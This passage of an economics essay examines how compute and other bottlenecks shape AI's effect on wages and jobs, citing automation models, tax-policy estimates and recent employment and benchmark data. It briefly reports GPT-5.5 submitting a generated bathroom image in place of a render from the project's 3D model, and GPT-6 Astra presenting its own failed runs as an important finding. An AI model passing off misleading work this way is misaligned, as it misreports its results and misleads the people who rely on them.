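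Tabarrok admits that this alone doesn't guarantee higher pay, since the goods people make could become so cheap that their makers earn less. He relies on new technology, more capital and demand for human services to prevent that. In Restrepo's model, AI's advantage also differs from task to task, yet the cost of computing power still caps wages once machines can do all the bottleneck work. Imperfect substitution therefore protects workers better during the transition than afterwards.

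In February 2025, the economist Philip Trammell described the conditions under which full automation would raise or lower wages. If doubling labour and capital doubles output, and capital still makes people even slightly more productive, wages normally rise. They reliably fall when machines are near-perfect substitutes for people and a fixed resource prevents output from keeping up with labour and capital. Trammell thinks fixed resources have only a weak effect today, because owners of natural resources receive a small share of income. Barnett commented that Trammell's conditions were almost exactly his own, so they disagree mainly about how likely those conditions are.

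Trammell also describes how wages could fall without a shortage of land. Suppose a builder can buy either cranes for human crews or robots that work alone. If the robots improve much faster than the cranes, the builder moves money from cranes to robots, and the crews produce less because they have fewer cranes. In the extreme, wages fall towards zero even though the economy has more capital than ever. Restrepo's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because workers who left for a zone without AI would still need cranes and would have to compete with robot owners for the money to buy them.

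### A race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study how fast automation can go before it reduces wages. In their model, a unit of capital can do any automated task as well as a unit of labour. People earn more than capital as long as labour is scarce in the tasks that only people can do. As machines take over more tasks, people crowd into the rest, until some of them have to compete directly with machines. Wages then equal the return on capital, which Korinek and Suh call a collapse.

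Wages collapse before full automation, once the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. This threshold is 50 per cent when the two amounts are equal and 91 per cent when there is ten times as much capital as labour. In one example with that much capital, wages climb steeply until machines do about 80 per cent of tasks and then drop by about 85 per cent.

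Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios in which capital can also grow.

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They grow by roughly 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are over |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
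| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some always stay human | They collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

With the numbers in these simulations, wages collapse to about 36 per cent of their starting level. Trammell disputes how low Korinek and Suh place wages under full automation, arguing that equally reasonable setups for the calculation could give almost any wage. He reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for the setup they chose. The simulations are therefore more informative about when wages collapse than about how far they fall.

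If some tasks always remain for people, the effect on wages depends on how fast automation proceeds. With the same numbers, wages grow fastest when machines take over 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, and they collapse in the long run above 18 per cent. Jones and Tonetti estimate far lower rates for the past, around 2 per cent in private business and just over 4 per cent in computing. But the 18 per cent threshold is the rate at which capital can grow in the model. If capital could grow by only 5 per cent a year, wages would collapse in the long run with automation above 5 per cent a year.

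A government could deliberately slow automation. When Korinek and Suh simulate this in the 20-year scenario, the limits start to hold back automation after 14 years, and wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The loss of output is small at first but eventually reaches almost all of what the economy could have produced.

### Shortages that people share with machines

In Korinek and Suh's model, a shortage of computing power and a shortage of minerals have opposite effects on wages. When machines suddenly become able to do a set of tasks but nobody has built the computing power this requires, people keep doing the work. Wages fall only as the computing power is built, and rise again after all workers have left those tasks.

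Korinek and Suh then add minerals in fixed supply that receive 10 per cent of income. Even under business as usual, wages peak after about 10 years and collapse after about 25, because scarce minerals limit the capital that makes people productive. This version leaves out technological progress. In another version, AI speeds up research and wages rise with output. They did not model fixed minerals and faster research together.

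The difference arises because people need land and energy to live, but not AI chips. Suppose a machine can replace an hour of someone's work using $20 of chip time and 2 units of energy. The person needs 10 units of energy, mostly for food and housing, for every hour they work. No employer will pay the person more for that hour than the machine's chip time and energy cost.

| Price of a unit of energy | Highest possible wage | Person's cost of living |
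|---|---|---|
| $1 | $22 | $10 |
| $2.50 | $25 | $25 |
| $10 | $40 | $100 |

A chip shortage helps this worker. If it raised the price of chip time from $20 to $80, the wage could cover the cost of living until energy reached $10 a unit instead of $2.50. An energy shortage hurts the worker, even though it also makes the machine more expensive, because a person needs more energy than the machine. If the machine needed more than 10 units, expensive energy would never price the person out of work. Barnett expects that AGI will eventually get more done than a person while using no more energy, since people tire and did not evolve for office work.

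Cheap goods can offset low wages only in part. Benjamin Jones points out that a shoemaker who competes with machines gets less for each pair of shoes but also pays less for everything else that machines make. Those lower prices help little with rent or food if land is the scarce resource.

Smith recognises that AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food, but he expects governments to prevent this by taxing the owners or limiting how much energy AI uses. Newman answers that politics, not comparative advantage, would then be protecting people. He is right, but if a rule reserved enough land and energy for people, chips would still be the limit on machines, as Smith's argument requires.

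The memory shortage that has raised the price of phones and laptops is a mild case of a shared shortage, because manufacturers can build more factories. A shared shortage of land would be more severe, because the supply of land can barely grow.

People can also own the scarce resource. Restrepo notes that even where land or energy is scarce, the combined income from wages and those resources would rise with AGI. Barnett expects people could live comfortably on dividends, welfare payments or charity after their wages fell below subsistence. But a tenant who owned no land or shares could become poorer while that combined income rose, since the rent would go to someone else.

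## Whether bottlenecks make the loss of work gradual or only later

A shortage of computing power can keep wages up, but only while it lasts. What happens to workers afterward depends on which jobs machines can do by then. If machines can already do a job but are too expensive, pay can fall over several years as they get cheaper. Where machines can't yet do the job, pay can stay up until they can and then drop suddenly.

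### Two paths to the same wage

Restrepo analyses both cases using the model behind his long-run results, in which an hour of a person's work ends up worth the computing power it saves. In a compute-limited transition, machines can do a task, but computing power is still too scarce or costly to use them for it. In a capability-limited transition, which he calls "algorithm-binding", computing power is plentiful and a task passes to machines as soon as they can do it. He assumes that all work is essential to growth, that each of a worker's tasks needs a different amount of computing power, and that more computing in one part of the economy makes labour more valuable in the others.

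An accountant keeps books, prepares tax returns and argues with the tax office. Suppose that computing power limits the transition, and that machines need the least of it to keep the books and the most to argue with the tax office.

1. As computing power gets cheaper, machines start on the books. Accountants' pay falls at the same rate as the price of computing power, and accountants gradually leave bookkeeping until machines do all of it.
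2. Pay recovers, because growing computing power elsewhere makes the accountants' remaining work more valuable.
3. Tax returns go the same way.
4. Machines take up the arguments last, once accountants' pay has risen to what the computing would cost. Accountants can go on doing this work, but their pay now follows the price of computing power.

Pay never jumps in this sequence, and total wages across the economy rise throughout.

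In a capability-limited transition, machines take over tasks in whatever order they learn them. When machines learn bookkeeping, employment in it drops at once and accountants crowd into their other tasks. Their pay can jump up or down. It is more likely to fall if the machine is only slightly cheaper than a person, because the small saving does little to raise demand for tax advice. Accountants earn a premium as long as the work can't be done without them. When machines learn the last of their tasks, accountants have no other tasks to move to, and their pay drops at once to the cost of the computing.

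That premium makes high pay a poor guide for someone choosing a new occupation. Pay in a job can rise for years because machines do all of it except one task, and the more it has risen, the further it falls once machines can do that task too. The rising pay of radiologists could reflect this pattern or lasting demand for their judgement, and pay alone is not enough to tell which.

### A worker on $40 an hour

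Suppose a worker earns $40 an hour, and the computing needed to replace that hour costs $160 today and halves in price every year.

| Year | Cost of the computing | Pay if machines already know the task | Pay if machines learn it in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $160 | $40 | $40 |
| 1 | $80 | $40 | $40 |
| 2 | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| 3 | $20 | $20 | $40 |
| 4 | $10 | $10 | $10 |

If machines can already do the task, the cost of using them falls to the worker's $40 after two years, and pay for the task then falls gradually to $10 by year four. If machines can't do the task until year four, pay drops from $40 to $10 at once. The example leaves out switching to other tasks, which is how most people in Restrepo's model avoid the drop in pay until their last task is automated.

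The worker whose pay drops suddenly is never paid less than the one whose pay falls gradually, and earns about $73,000 more over the two years in a full-time job. A late, sudden loss is therefore better than an early, gradual one if the worker does nothing in response. But a gradual fall gives the worker a warning. Suppose the worker can train in the evenings for two years for a job that pays $30 an hour, and that the price of computing keeps halving.

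| What happens | Earnings, years 2–4 | Earnings, years 4–6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay starts to slide in year 2, and the worker starts training | $87,000 | $120,000 | $207,000 |
| Pay drops without warning in year 4, and the worker starts training | $160,000 | $22,000 | $182,000 |
| Pay drops in year 4, but the worker knew in year 2 and trained | $160,000 | $120,000 | $280,000 |

The slide leaves the worker $25,000 better off than the unannounced drop. A drop that the worker sees coming is better than either, by a much larger amount, because a delay is worth much more to workers who know how long it will last. Workers can get more warning when compute is the bottleneck, since they can see that a machine can already do the job at $160 an hour, and its price gives some idea of the time left. Prices give no such guide to when a machine will learn to do something it can't yet do.

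A gradual loss of work can still be fast. If computing got cheaper only through better chips, whose performance per dollar has recently risen by about 49 per cent a year, the fall from $40 to $10 would take about three and a half years. But Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of language-model performance falls at least ninefold a year, and at that rate it would take less than eight months.

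The smooth path also requires pay to fall gradually. Few employers would cut someone's pay by three-quarters over two years, and minimum-wage laws might forbid it. An employer who can't cut pay will stop hiring or dismiss people soon after the machine becomes cheaper. The worker in the third column of the first table would then lose their job soon after year two, as abruptly as the other worker does in year four.

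### One worker and a whole economy

Job losses that are sudden for each worker can still look gradual in national statistics. If a thousand occupations of equal size lost their last task to machines on unrelated dates spread over 20 years, about 50 would disappear each year. Total employment in them would shrink steadily, even though the workers in each occupation would all lose their jobs at once.

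The dates may be related, though, because one general-purpose model can learn many tasks. A single release could therefore affect many occupations in the same month. Thompson and colleagues expect a complicated mixture, because tasks differ enormously in how much computing they take and in what machines still have to learn. Both limits can also delay the automation of the same job, one after the other. Machines might learn to run a long legal case next year but remain too expensive to use for it until several years later. In that case, the shortage of computing power makes the loss of work gradual instead of sudden, which is the most a bottleneck can help a worker without saving the job.

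### How a delay builds up a backlog

A bottleneck can also make losses more sudden than they would otherwise be. This happens when one obstacle delays the automation of many kinds of work while machines keep improving.

Suppose that every year machines become good and cheap enough to replace another 3 per cent of the workforce. With no obstacle, they displace 3 per cent a year. If a single rule stops every firm from using them for five years, machines could replace 15 per cent of the workforce when the rule ends. If firms respond within a year, machines displace 18 per cent in the sixth year, which equals the six-year total without the rule.

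If five separate rules each covered a fifth of the work and ended a year apart, displacement would peak in the sixth year at 6 per cent instead of 18 per cent. If firms had to reorganise first and took ten years to clear the backlog, the backlog would add only 1.5 percentage points a year to the usual displacement of 3 per cent. Slow reorganisation would therefore protect workers from losing the backlogged work all at once, though it would not stop machines from improving.

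Rules, missing skills and shortages differ in how abruptly they end. A rule that requires a licensed person to sign every document can end on the day a legislature repeals it. A single new model can supply a missing skill. If machines could do most of an office job but lost track of long assignments, solving that problem would open many occupations to machines at once. A chip shortage usually eases more slowly, because supply grows factory by factory and each addition goes to the most valuable uses not yet supplied.

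Colombia's opening to foreign trade shows what can happen when a government removes one barrier quickly. Foreign producers could already make many goods more cheaply than Colombian ones, but tariffs and other charges, equivalent to a tax of around 75 per cent, kept many of them out. Lehr and Restrepo (2024) describe in *Optimal Gradualism* how the government planned a gradual reform in 1990 but sped it up, partly because it feared that opponents would stop it halfway. The effective tariff fell by 45 percentage points in two years. Imports rose from 10 per cent of national output in 1989 to 15 per cent in 1993.

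Lehr and Restrepo estimate that only about 3 per cent of workers left the exposed industries each year. They calculate that, at that rate, Colombia should still have had a quarter of its original tariffs in 2000. Cutting tariffs as fast as it did would have made sense only if about 20 per cent of workers had left each year. The calculation also applies to machines, because in their model a cheaper foreign shoe and a cheaper machine-made shoe have the same effect on a shoemaker's pay.

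### Automation in recessions

A recession can also trigger job losses that firms had postponed. A firm may know for years that software could replace some of its clerks but delay the change, because reorganising would interrupt profitable work and dismissals would upset the staff. When sales collapse, there is less work to interrupt, and the firm is dismissing people anyway.

The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found in 2012 that 92 per cent of the decline in American routine jobs since the mid-1980s had occurred within 12 months of a recession. Routine jobs, such as filing or assembly, follow set procedures and are the easiest for computers and industrial robots to take over. The three recessions and the year before and after each made up about a third of that period, so the losses were much more concentrated than chance would produce.

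That figure does not show that machines caused the losses. Recessions hit factories and building sites especially hard, and both employ many routine workers. Employment of almost every kind also tends to fall in recessions and grow between them, so any shrinking occupation will lose most of its jobs in recessions, whatever the cause. Technology might explain why the jobs did not come back but not why they were lost during recessions.

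Hershbein and Kahn's *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* offers a better test because it compares American cities that had access to the same technology but suffered differently in the recession that began in 2007. Employers in harder-hit cities raised the skill requirements in their job advertisements more than employers elsewhere did. The same cities and firms also tended to invest more in equipment. Skill requirements rose most for office jobs with routine mental work.

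The higher requirements lasted until at least the end of 2015. If employers had raised them only because many people were looking for work, the requirements should have faded as the labour market recovered. An earlier version of the study, Hershbein and Kahn (2016), found the change in the people firms employed as well as in their job advertisements. The change came partly from firms raising their requirements and partly from newer firms replacing older ones. This is fairly strong evidence that the recession sped up a change in how firms worked, but weaker evidence about how many people machines displaced, since the study measured the skills employers wanted rather than the tasks machines took over.

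Pay changed more smoothly. Estimates by the economist Guido Matias Cortes, reproduced by Lehr and Restrepo, show that pay in routine occupations fell by 22 to 30 per cent relative to other occupations after 1985. The decline took place over about two decades, although the published curves show three-year averages, which would hide a brief, sharp fall.

For workers, whether job losses come all at once matters more than how many there are in total. Hershbein and Kahn, quoted in the Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?*, conclude that when change comes in episodes, many people's skills lose value together, whereas gradual change would require retraining "on a much smaller scale at any given time". Workers displaced in a recession also have to look for jobs when the fewest employers are hiring.

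A financial crisis in the AI industry could make people lose work faster even while machines improved more slowly. Construction of new data centers would slow, but if the crisis also caused a recession, other firms would have a reason to make changes they had been postponing.

### What a slower pace is worth

A government could slow automation deliberately, and economists have estimated how much it should. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, pay in a disrupted job equals the cost of having a machine do the same work, including any tax on the machine. If the machine does an hour's work for $20, a 10 per cent tax lets the worker earn $22. The government shares the revenue equally among all households. As disrupted workers find other jobs, fewer of them benefit from the tax, and the best tax rate falls to zero.

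A small tax of this kind reduces output only slightly, because the first machines that firms give up are those that were barely cheaper than a person. It also raises pay for everyone still in a disrupted job when they need it most.

Lehr and Restrepo fitted the model to the automation of American routine jobs. Workers who held such jobs in 1985 had 16 per cent less income growth by 2007 than similar workers in other jobs. To reproduce that gap, they had to set the rate at which workers leave disrupted occupations at only 2.7 per cent a year, with another 2 per cent leaving as new generations replace old ones. At those rates, half the workers are still in those occupations after about 15 years. In the model, the expected wages of people who started in disrupted jobs fall by 12 per cent between 1985 and 2000 and do not recover until 2025.

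The best tax on automation starts at 7 to 16 per cent, depending on how well households can save, borrow and share risks, and then declines. In the version where households can do all three, it falls to 2.5 per cent by 2010. When households can save, the best policy holds back almost all automation for the first four or five years, which Lehr and Restrepo compare to announcing a technology and promising to deploy it later. People use the time to save and to move, like the worker on $40 an hour who had two years' notice.

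Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that automation can be too fast even for a government that does not care about inequality. A displaced worker may expect to earn a decent wage again in a few years but can't borrow against it to pay this year's rent. A firm deciding when to automate discounts future profits at the market interest rate. It ignores that its machines cut workers' incomes when those workers are short of cash. Delaying some automation moves income to the years when displaced workers value it most.

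Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to American data from 1980 onwards. In the model, people who change occupation lose 18 per cent of their productivity, and some spend months out of work on the way. The half-life of automation, the time it takes to get halfway to its final level, is 16 years without intervention and 22 years under the best policy. If the same share of the remaining automation happened every year, about 16 per cent of it would happen during a four-year training course without intervention, and about 12 per cent under the best policy.

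The table compares the two sets of results. It measures benefits and costs as a permanent percentage change in what people can spend.

| | Lehr and Restrepo | Beraja and Zorzi |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on automation at the start | 7–16% | About 5%, rising to 6.5–7% over a decade |
| Tax about 25 years later | A few per cent or less | Close to zero |
| Benefit to workers in automated jobs | 2–4 percentage points | 0.80% |
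| Cost to other workers | 1–2 percentage points | 0.19%, and 0.08% for new generations |

Both models support slowing automation modestly and temporarily, but not stopping it. The size of the benefit is much less certain. Beraja and Zorzi put the overall gain at 0.20 per cent in their published article, down from 4 per cent in their working paper, Beraja and Zorzi (2022).

Both are also models of a slow transition. AI could displace office workers much faster than computers displaced clerks, and Beraja and Zorzi report that slowing automation brings a larger benefit when the pay of automated workers falls behind more quickly. But they also find that automation raises consumption by only 5.3 per cent over 40 years, so little is lost by postponing it. If AI brought much larger gains, a slowdown would prevent more harm but also delay more of those gains, and we can't tell from these estimates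 which effect would grow more.

### Paying displaced workers instead

Lehr and Restrepo acknowledge that there would be no reason to slow the machines if a government could identify everyone whose job a machine had taken and pay them directly. Their case for a tax on machines depends on how hard it is to tell a displaced worker from someone who is out of work for another reason. The tax helps only people in the affected jobs, whereas a more generous benefit system also helps people who work less in order to claim it. With the existing American benefit system in place, the best tax is smaller and ends sooner.

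Direct payments would also be expensive. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that matching the effect of their tax would cost about $19,000 for each worker in an automated occupation, or roughly $1.1 trillion over the whole transition. The American programme for workers displaced by trade had a budget of $551 million in 2022.

Slowing automation may encourage people to stay in disappearing jobs, and payments can do the same. When Lehr and Restrepo let workers in their model choose how hard to look for other work, the best tax on automation falls faster. In some versions it becomes a subsidy by 2020, to give people a reason to move. Protection works best if workers believe it will end on schedule. Colombia's government worried instead that a slow reform might never finish.

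### Older workers and slower adoption

The best speed of automation also depends on the age of the workforce. In *Too Old to Adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) adds age to his earlier model of a queue for retraining. Drawing on research about displaced workers, he assumes that older workers complete retraining at 60 per cent of the rate of younger ones and give up more readily. They also spend longer in the queue, so they have more time to become discouraged. Fast automation in an old workforce therefore drives more people out of work permanently than the sum of the separate effects of speed and age.

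According to the model, a country with older displaced workers should therefore automate more slowly. It should also spend more on training, at a time when pensions and health care are taking more of its budget. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had 31 people of retirement age for every 100 of working age in 2023, and it projects 52 by 2060.

This may count against delay, because a workforce that waits ten years to automate will be older when it does. Levy Yeyati derived a condition under which automating earlier would certainly be better for this reason. With typical figures for rich countries, the harm from waiting is only about 2 per cent of what the condition requires. This suggests that ageing is a weak reason to hurry, though it does not prove that waiting is better. His ranking of young and old workforces is more reliable than any particular speed, because the speeds depend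 on how heavily he chooses to weigh permanent job loss.

### The price of waiting

Delay also postpones the cheaper or better goods and services the machines would have brought. A two-year delay loses twice the yearly gain the technology would eventually bring, however gradually that gain arrives. That is a tenth of one year's national income for an innovation that eventually raises income by 5 per cent, and a whole year's income for one that raises it by 50 per cent. People who would never have lost their jobs bear much of this loss, including patients waiting for treatments and people not yet in work.

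In Lehr and Restrepo's results, workers outside the disrupted jobs gain 8 per cent from automation if the government does nothing. The best tax reduces that gain by 1 to 2 percentage points and turns disrupted workers' loss of 1 to 3 per cent into a small gain. Many people would think this exchange fair. Its terms are favourable partly because the government chooses which machines to delay, for how long and at what price.

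### Planned slowdowns and accidental shortages

In a shortage, nobody chooses which machines are held back. The nearest equivalent in Lehr and Restrepo's model is a case where the technology for automating routine jobs improves half as fast. Disrupted workers get more time, as they do under a tax, but overall welfare falls by 0.42 per cent because every machine costs more to make, including those that save the most labour, and the government collects no revenue to share out. More generally, Lehr and Restrepo show that once the best tax is in place, faster technological progress always raises welfare, because the government can use the tax to control how quickly firms adopt the technology.

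Like a tax, a chip shortage raises the price of machine time and with it the highest wage a person can ask for. But the extra money goes to whoever owns the chips. A shortage also ends when factories open or demand falls, and people in the industry disagree by a year or more about when that will happen. Workers therefore can't plan training around its end as they could around a tax with a published schedule.

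A shortage of computing power also gives the most time to workers whose tasks need the most computing, and they are not necessarily the workers who most need it. Lehr and Restrepo's best tax, by contrast, varies between occupations according to how hard and how fast automation hits each one. In the version where households can save and share risks, the 1996 tax is 4.5 per cent on machines that replace clerks and 6.1 per cent on those that replace production workers. Chips are scarcer for agents that work all day than for routine letters, so a shortage in 2026 protects programmers more than clerical workers. Programmers tend to have savings and skills that other employers want, while clerical workers make up much of the group that Manning and Aguirre found least able to cope with losing a job.

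## What employment records show so far

American payroll records through June 2026 show employment still growing, even in the occupations most exposed to AI. The clearest loss is among people in their early twenties, whom employers in those occupations now hire less often. In the year to November 2026, the share of freelance projects completed by the best AI agent rose from 2.5% to 40%. If there were no bottlenecks between what machines can do and who has a job, employment in exposed occupations would fall about as fast as the machines improved.

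### Agents on freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance work. According to the technology news site The Decoder, it includes 240 projects worth $144,000 in total. In one, the agent must redraw an engagement ring around a differently cut stone and supply a 3D model and realistic pictures. Human judges compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well.

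The best score was 2.5 per cent in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. The best score has therefore doubled roughly every three months, which can't continue for long because two more doublings would take it past 100 per cent.

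Some of the rise came from a better setup for the agents. By mid-2026 the testers gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised its drafts. Employers could arrange all of this too, so the rise counts as progress in what firms can buy, though not all of it came from better models.

A rough calculation shows how a higher success rate could suddenly make Fable 5 cheaper than a freelancer. The testers allowed it up to $150 of computing per project, and the average project was worth $600. If a client paid the full $150 for every attempt and could use only the successful ones, each usable project would cost about $950 at a success rate of 15.8 per cent, and about $360 at 41.3 per cent. Many attempts would cost less than the maximum, but the client would also have to work out which ones succeeded.

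That checking is hard to automate. An AI judge tested by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3 per cent. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator. The picture should have been rendered from the project's 3D model, but only someone who opened that model would have noticed that it was a malformed, untextured mass.

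Agents also did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but in minutes they finished some coding and digital art projects that would have taken a person hours. METR's finding that the length of task AI can complete doubles every few months is therefore little help in predicting which freelancers will lose work next.

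### One employer's own tasks

Epoch AI tested whether models could do the work of its own staff. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a trial of six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders used the standards that Epoch AI applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. In a follow-up published in November (Hong, 2026), Fable 5.2 reached 82 per cent, but none of the six models in that round met the full standard on any task.

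Work that meets most of the requirements can still be useless. In October GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them so little text that 22 per cent of the runs gave no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. A manager who received this from an employee would have to find the error, explain it and ask for the experiment to be rerun.

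The zero pass rate can understate automation, though. Epoch AI had already removed one task, drawing basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Staff now partly automate that step. If a test drops each task once machines can usually do it, the pass rate can stay at zero for years while the employer automates much of its work.

Freelance projects also suit machines better than most jobs do. The projects come with a written brief and the necessary files, whereas an employee often has to find out what the task is. Mollick (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs. An agent that can complete 41 per cent of remote projects is therefore far from able to replace 41 per cent of workers, even remote ones.

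### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The most closely watched evidence on employment comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the records from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could affect, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

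| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the sample | +6% |
| Everyone in the most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed fifths | About +10% |
| Aged 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in other occupations. The shortfall had been 15 per cent in July 2025.

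A comparison of this kind can overstate how much work has disappeared. For example, if two groups of 100 young people would have worked in exposed jobs and other jobs, but employers fill ten fewer exposed jobs and those ten people start in other jobs instead, the numbers become 90 and 110. The gap is 18 per cent, although nobody is out of work. The real figures look somewhat like this, because total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell only 2 per cent. But employment in the whole sample grew 6 per cent in the same period, so young people missed out on growth that older workers shared.

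The total effect is also small so far. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 per cent of them worked in the two most exposed fifths in 2022. Even if AI caused the entire gap, the missing jobs would amount to about 1.2 per cent of the sample's employment, spread over three and a half years.

### Vacancies that employers did not fill

The decline came from reduced hiring. Since 2022, young workers in exposed occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, as have young workers in other occupations, but employers have hired fewer replacements.

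This makes the number of jobs a delayed measure of what employers are doing. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers aged 22 to 25, and a quarter of them turn 26 each year. If employers cut hiring from 25 replacements a year to 20 and keep it there, the number of young workers falls to 95 after one year, 91 after two and 88 after three, and keeps falling towards 80. The gap widens for years after a single cut, so the gap's growth from 15 to 19 per cent doesn't by itself show that AI's effect is getting stronger.

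A general freeze in hiring would hurt young people most, whatever its cause, because more of them are looking for a first job. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence between exposed and unexposed jobs among people aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree. In those groups, the two kinds of job are more alike in how much they depend on new recruits, so a general freeze is a less likely explanation.

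How people use AI in each occupation is better evidence that AI is involved. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation of that kind of use. The effect was steadily weaker for older workers. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where users mostly work with the model. Rising interest rates or a shift to remote work would not obviously produce this pattern.

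Base pay followed much the same trend in exposed occupations as in others. Employers find it easier to leave a job unfilled than to cut someone's salary, which may explain why employment adjusted first. The records exclude bonuses and shares, which make up much of the pay in some exposed occupations.

### Other explanations for the gap

Education is the most serious rival explanation. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and employers may have lost interest in young graduates for reasons other than AI, such as the disruption of their schooling during the pandemic. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample, it shrinks from 19 points to 6, which is not statistically significant. The larger figures may still be right if AI replaces the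 kind of knowledge that degrees teach, because adjusting for education would then remove part of AI's effect.

Some of the decline also reversed an earlier boom. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose 13 points by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. It was back near its 2018–2019 level by November 2022 and kept falling for more than three years, so the end of the boom accounts for less than half of the total fall.

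Researchers also disagree about how much remote work accounts for the link between AI exposure and hiring. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that the link weakened greatly when they allowed for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method as closely as they could to payroll data and found that the link remained.

National surveys give a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell 13 points behind their employment in the least exposed in the ADP sample, but only 2 points behind in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The 2-point gap could be due to chance. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly match, at 23 and 21 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs for young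 people growing much faster than other jobs. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses explain part of this difference. Young people who once would have joined large private firms may also now work for employers that ADP's sample barely covers.

Several studies find little effect. The Yale Budget Lab and the Economic Innovation Group both found no widespread decline in exposed occupations, which matches the payroll records for workers of all ages. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations. The Danish data show which workers used AI, whereas the ADP study infers exposure from occupation. But the surveys took place in 2023 and 2024, before agents could reliably complete long tasks.

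These results are compatible, because a loss of about 1 per cent of jobs, concentrated among people in their early twenties, would barely show in figures for whole occupations. There is good evidence that large white-collar employers are hiring fewer young people for work exposed to AI, but the evidence that AI is the main cause is only suggestive. The 19 per cent figure probably overstates the change in the country as a whole.

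### Call centers

Customer service is among the easiest work to automate with chatbots, and companies can also move it between countries. Major American companies have cut thousands of customer service jobs in the United States while AI has changed how the industry works, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*.

In the Philippines, by contrast, call centers nearly doubled their workforce between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, an average growth rate of a little under 8 per cent a year. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, so the average doesn't show whether growth has slowed since chatbots spread.

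One explanation is that AI makes each call cheaper, so companies offer more customer service and need more people. Fortune (2026) also quotes the economist Emma Harrington, who thinks AI helps companies buy labour abroad by making language less of a barrier. An earlier study found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 per cent. The sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky says more simply that AI may not yet be good enough to do the work alone.

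If Harrington is right, the Philippine figures are a poor guide to the total amount of human work. If AI helps an American company move 1,000 jobs to Manila, where only 900 people are needed to do the work, employment rises by 900 in the Philippines but falls by 100 worldwide. Only a count of call center workers in all countries could show whether new demand has made up for automation.

### Why improvement and job loss can differ so much

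The Remote Labor Index score rose about 16-fold in a year, and employment in the most exposed occupations grew. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the outpacing argument, that better machines quickly reduce employment. It does not show that a bottleneck is responsible, or identify which one, because a machine can improve enormously and still not be good enough to displace anyone. Each possible explanation can be tested.

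| What keeps job losses low | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Scarce computing power | Rising prices, tighter usage limits and customers who can't buy enough |
| Slow adoption | Falling prices, idle machines and large differences between similar firms |
| Unreliable machines | Wide use for drafts and advice, with people still checking the results |
| Rising demand | More output from exposed occupations, with steady or growing employment |
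| Time lags | Less hiring before there are more dismissals |

### What prices and usage limits suggest

In November 2026 Anthropic charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2. Digital Matters' *Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) puts the price cut at 20 per cent. The new model generates text up to 30 per cent faster than its predecessor. A company that was turning customers away would have little reason to cut prices unless it could now serve more of them with the same chips or feared losing them to a competitor.

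Rents for older chips rose in the same year, which suggests scarcity. The two facts are consistent if better software and newer hardware produce more tokens per dollar of computing. The price of the finished work matters more than the rent of a chip to an employer that wants to automate a task.

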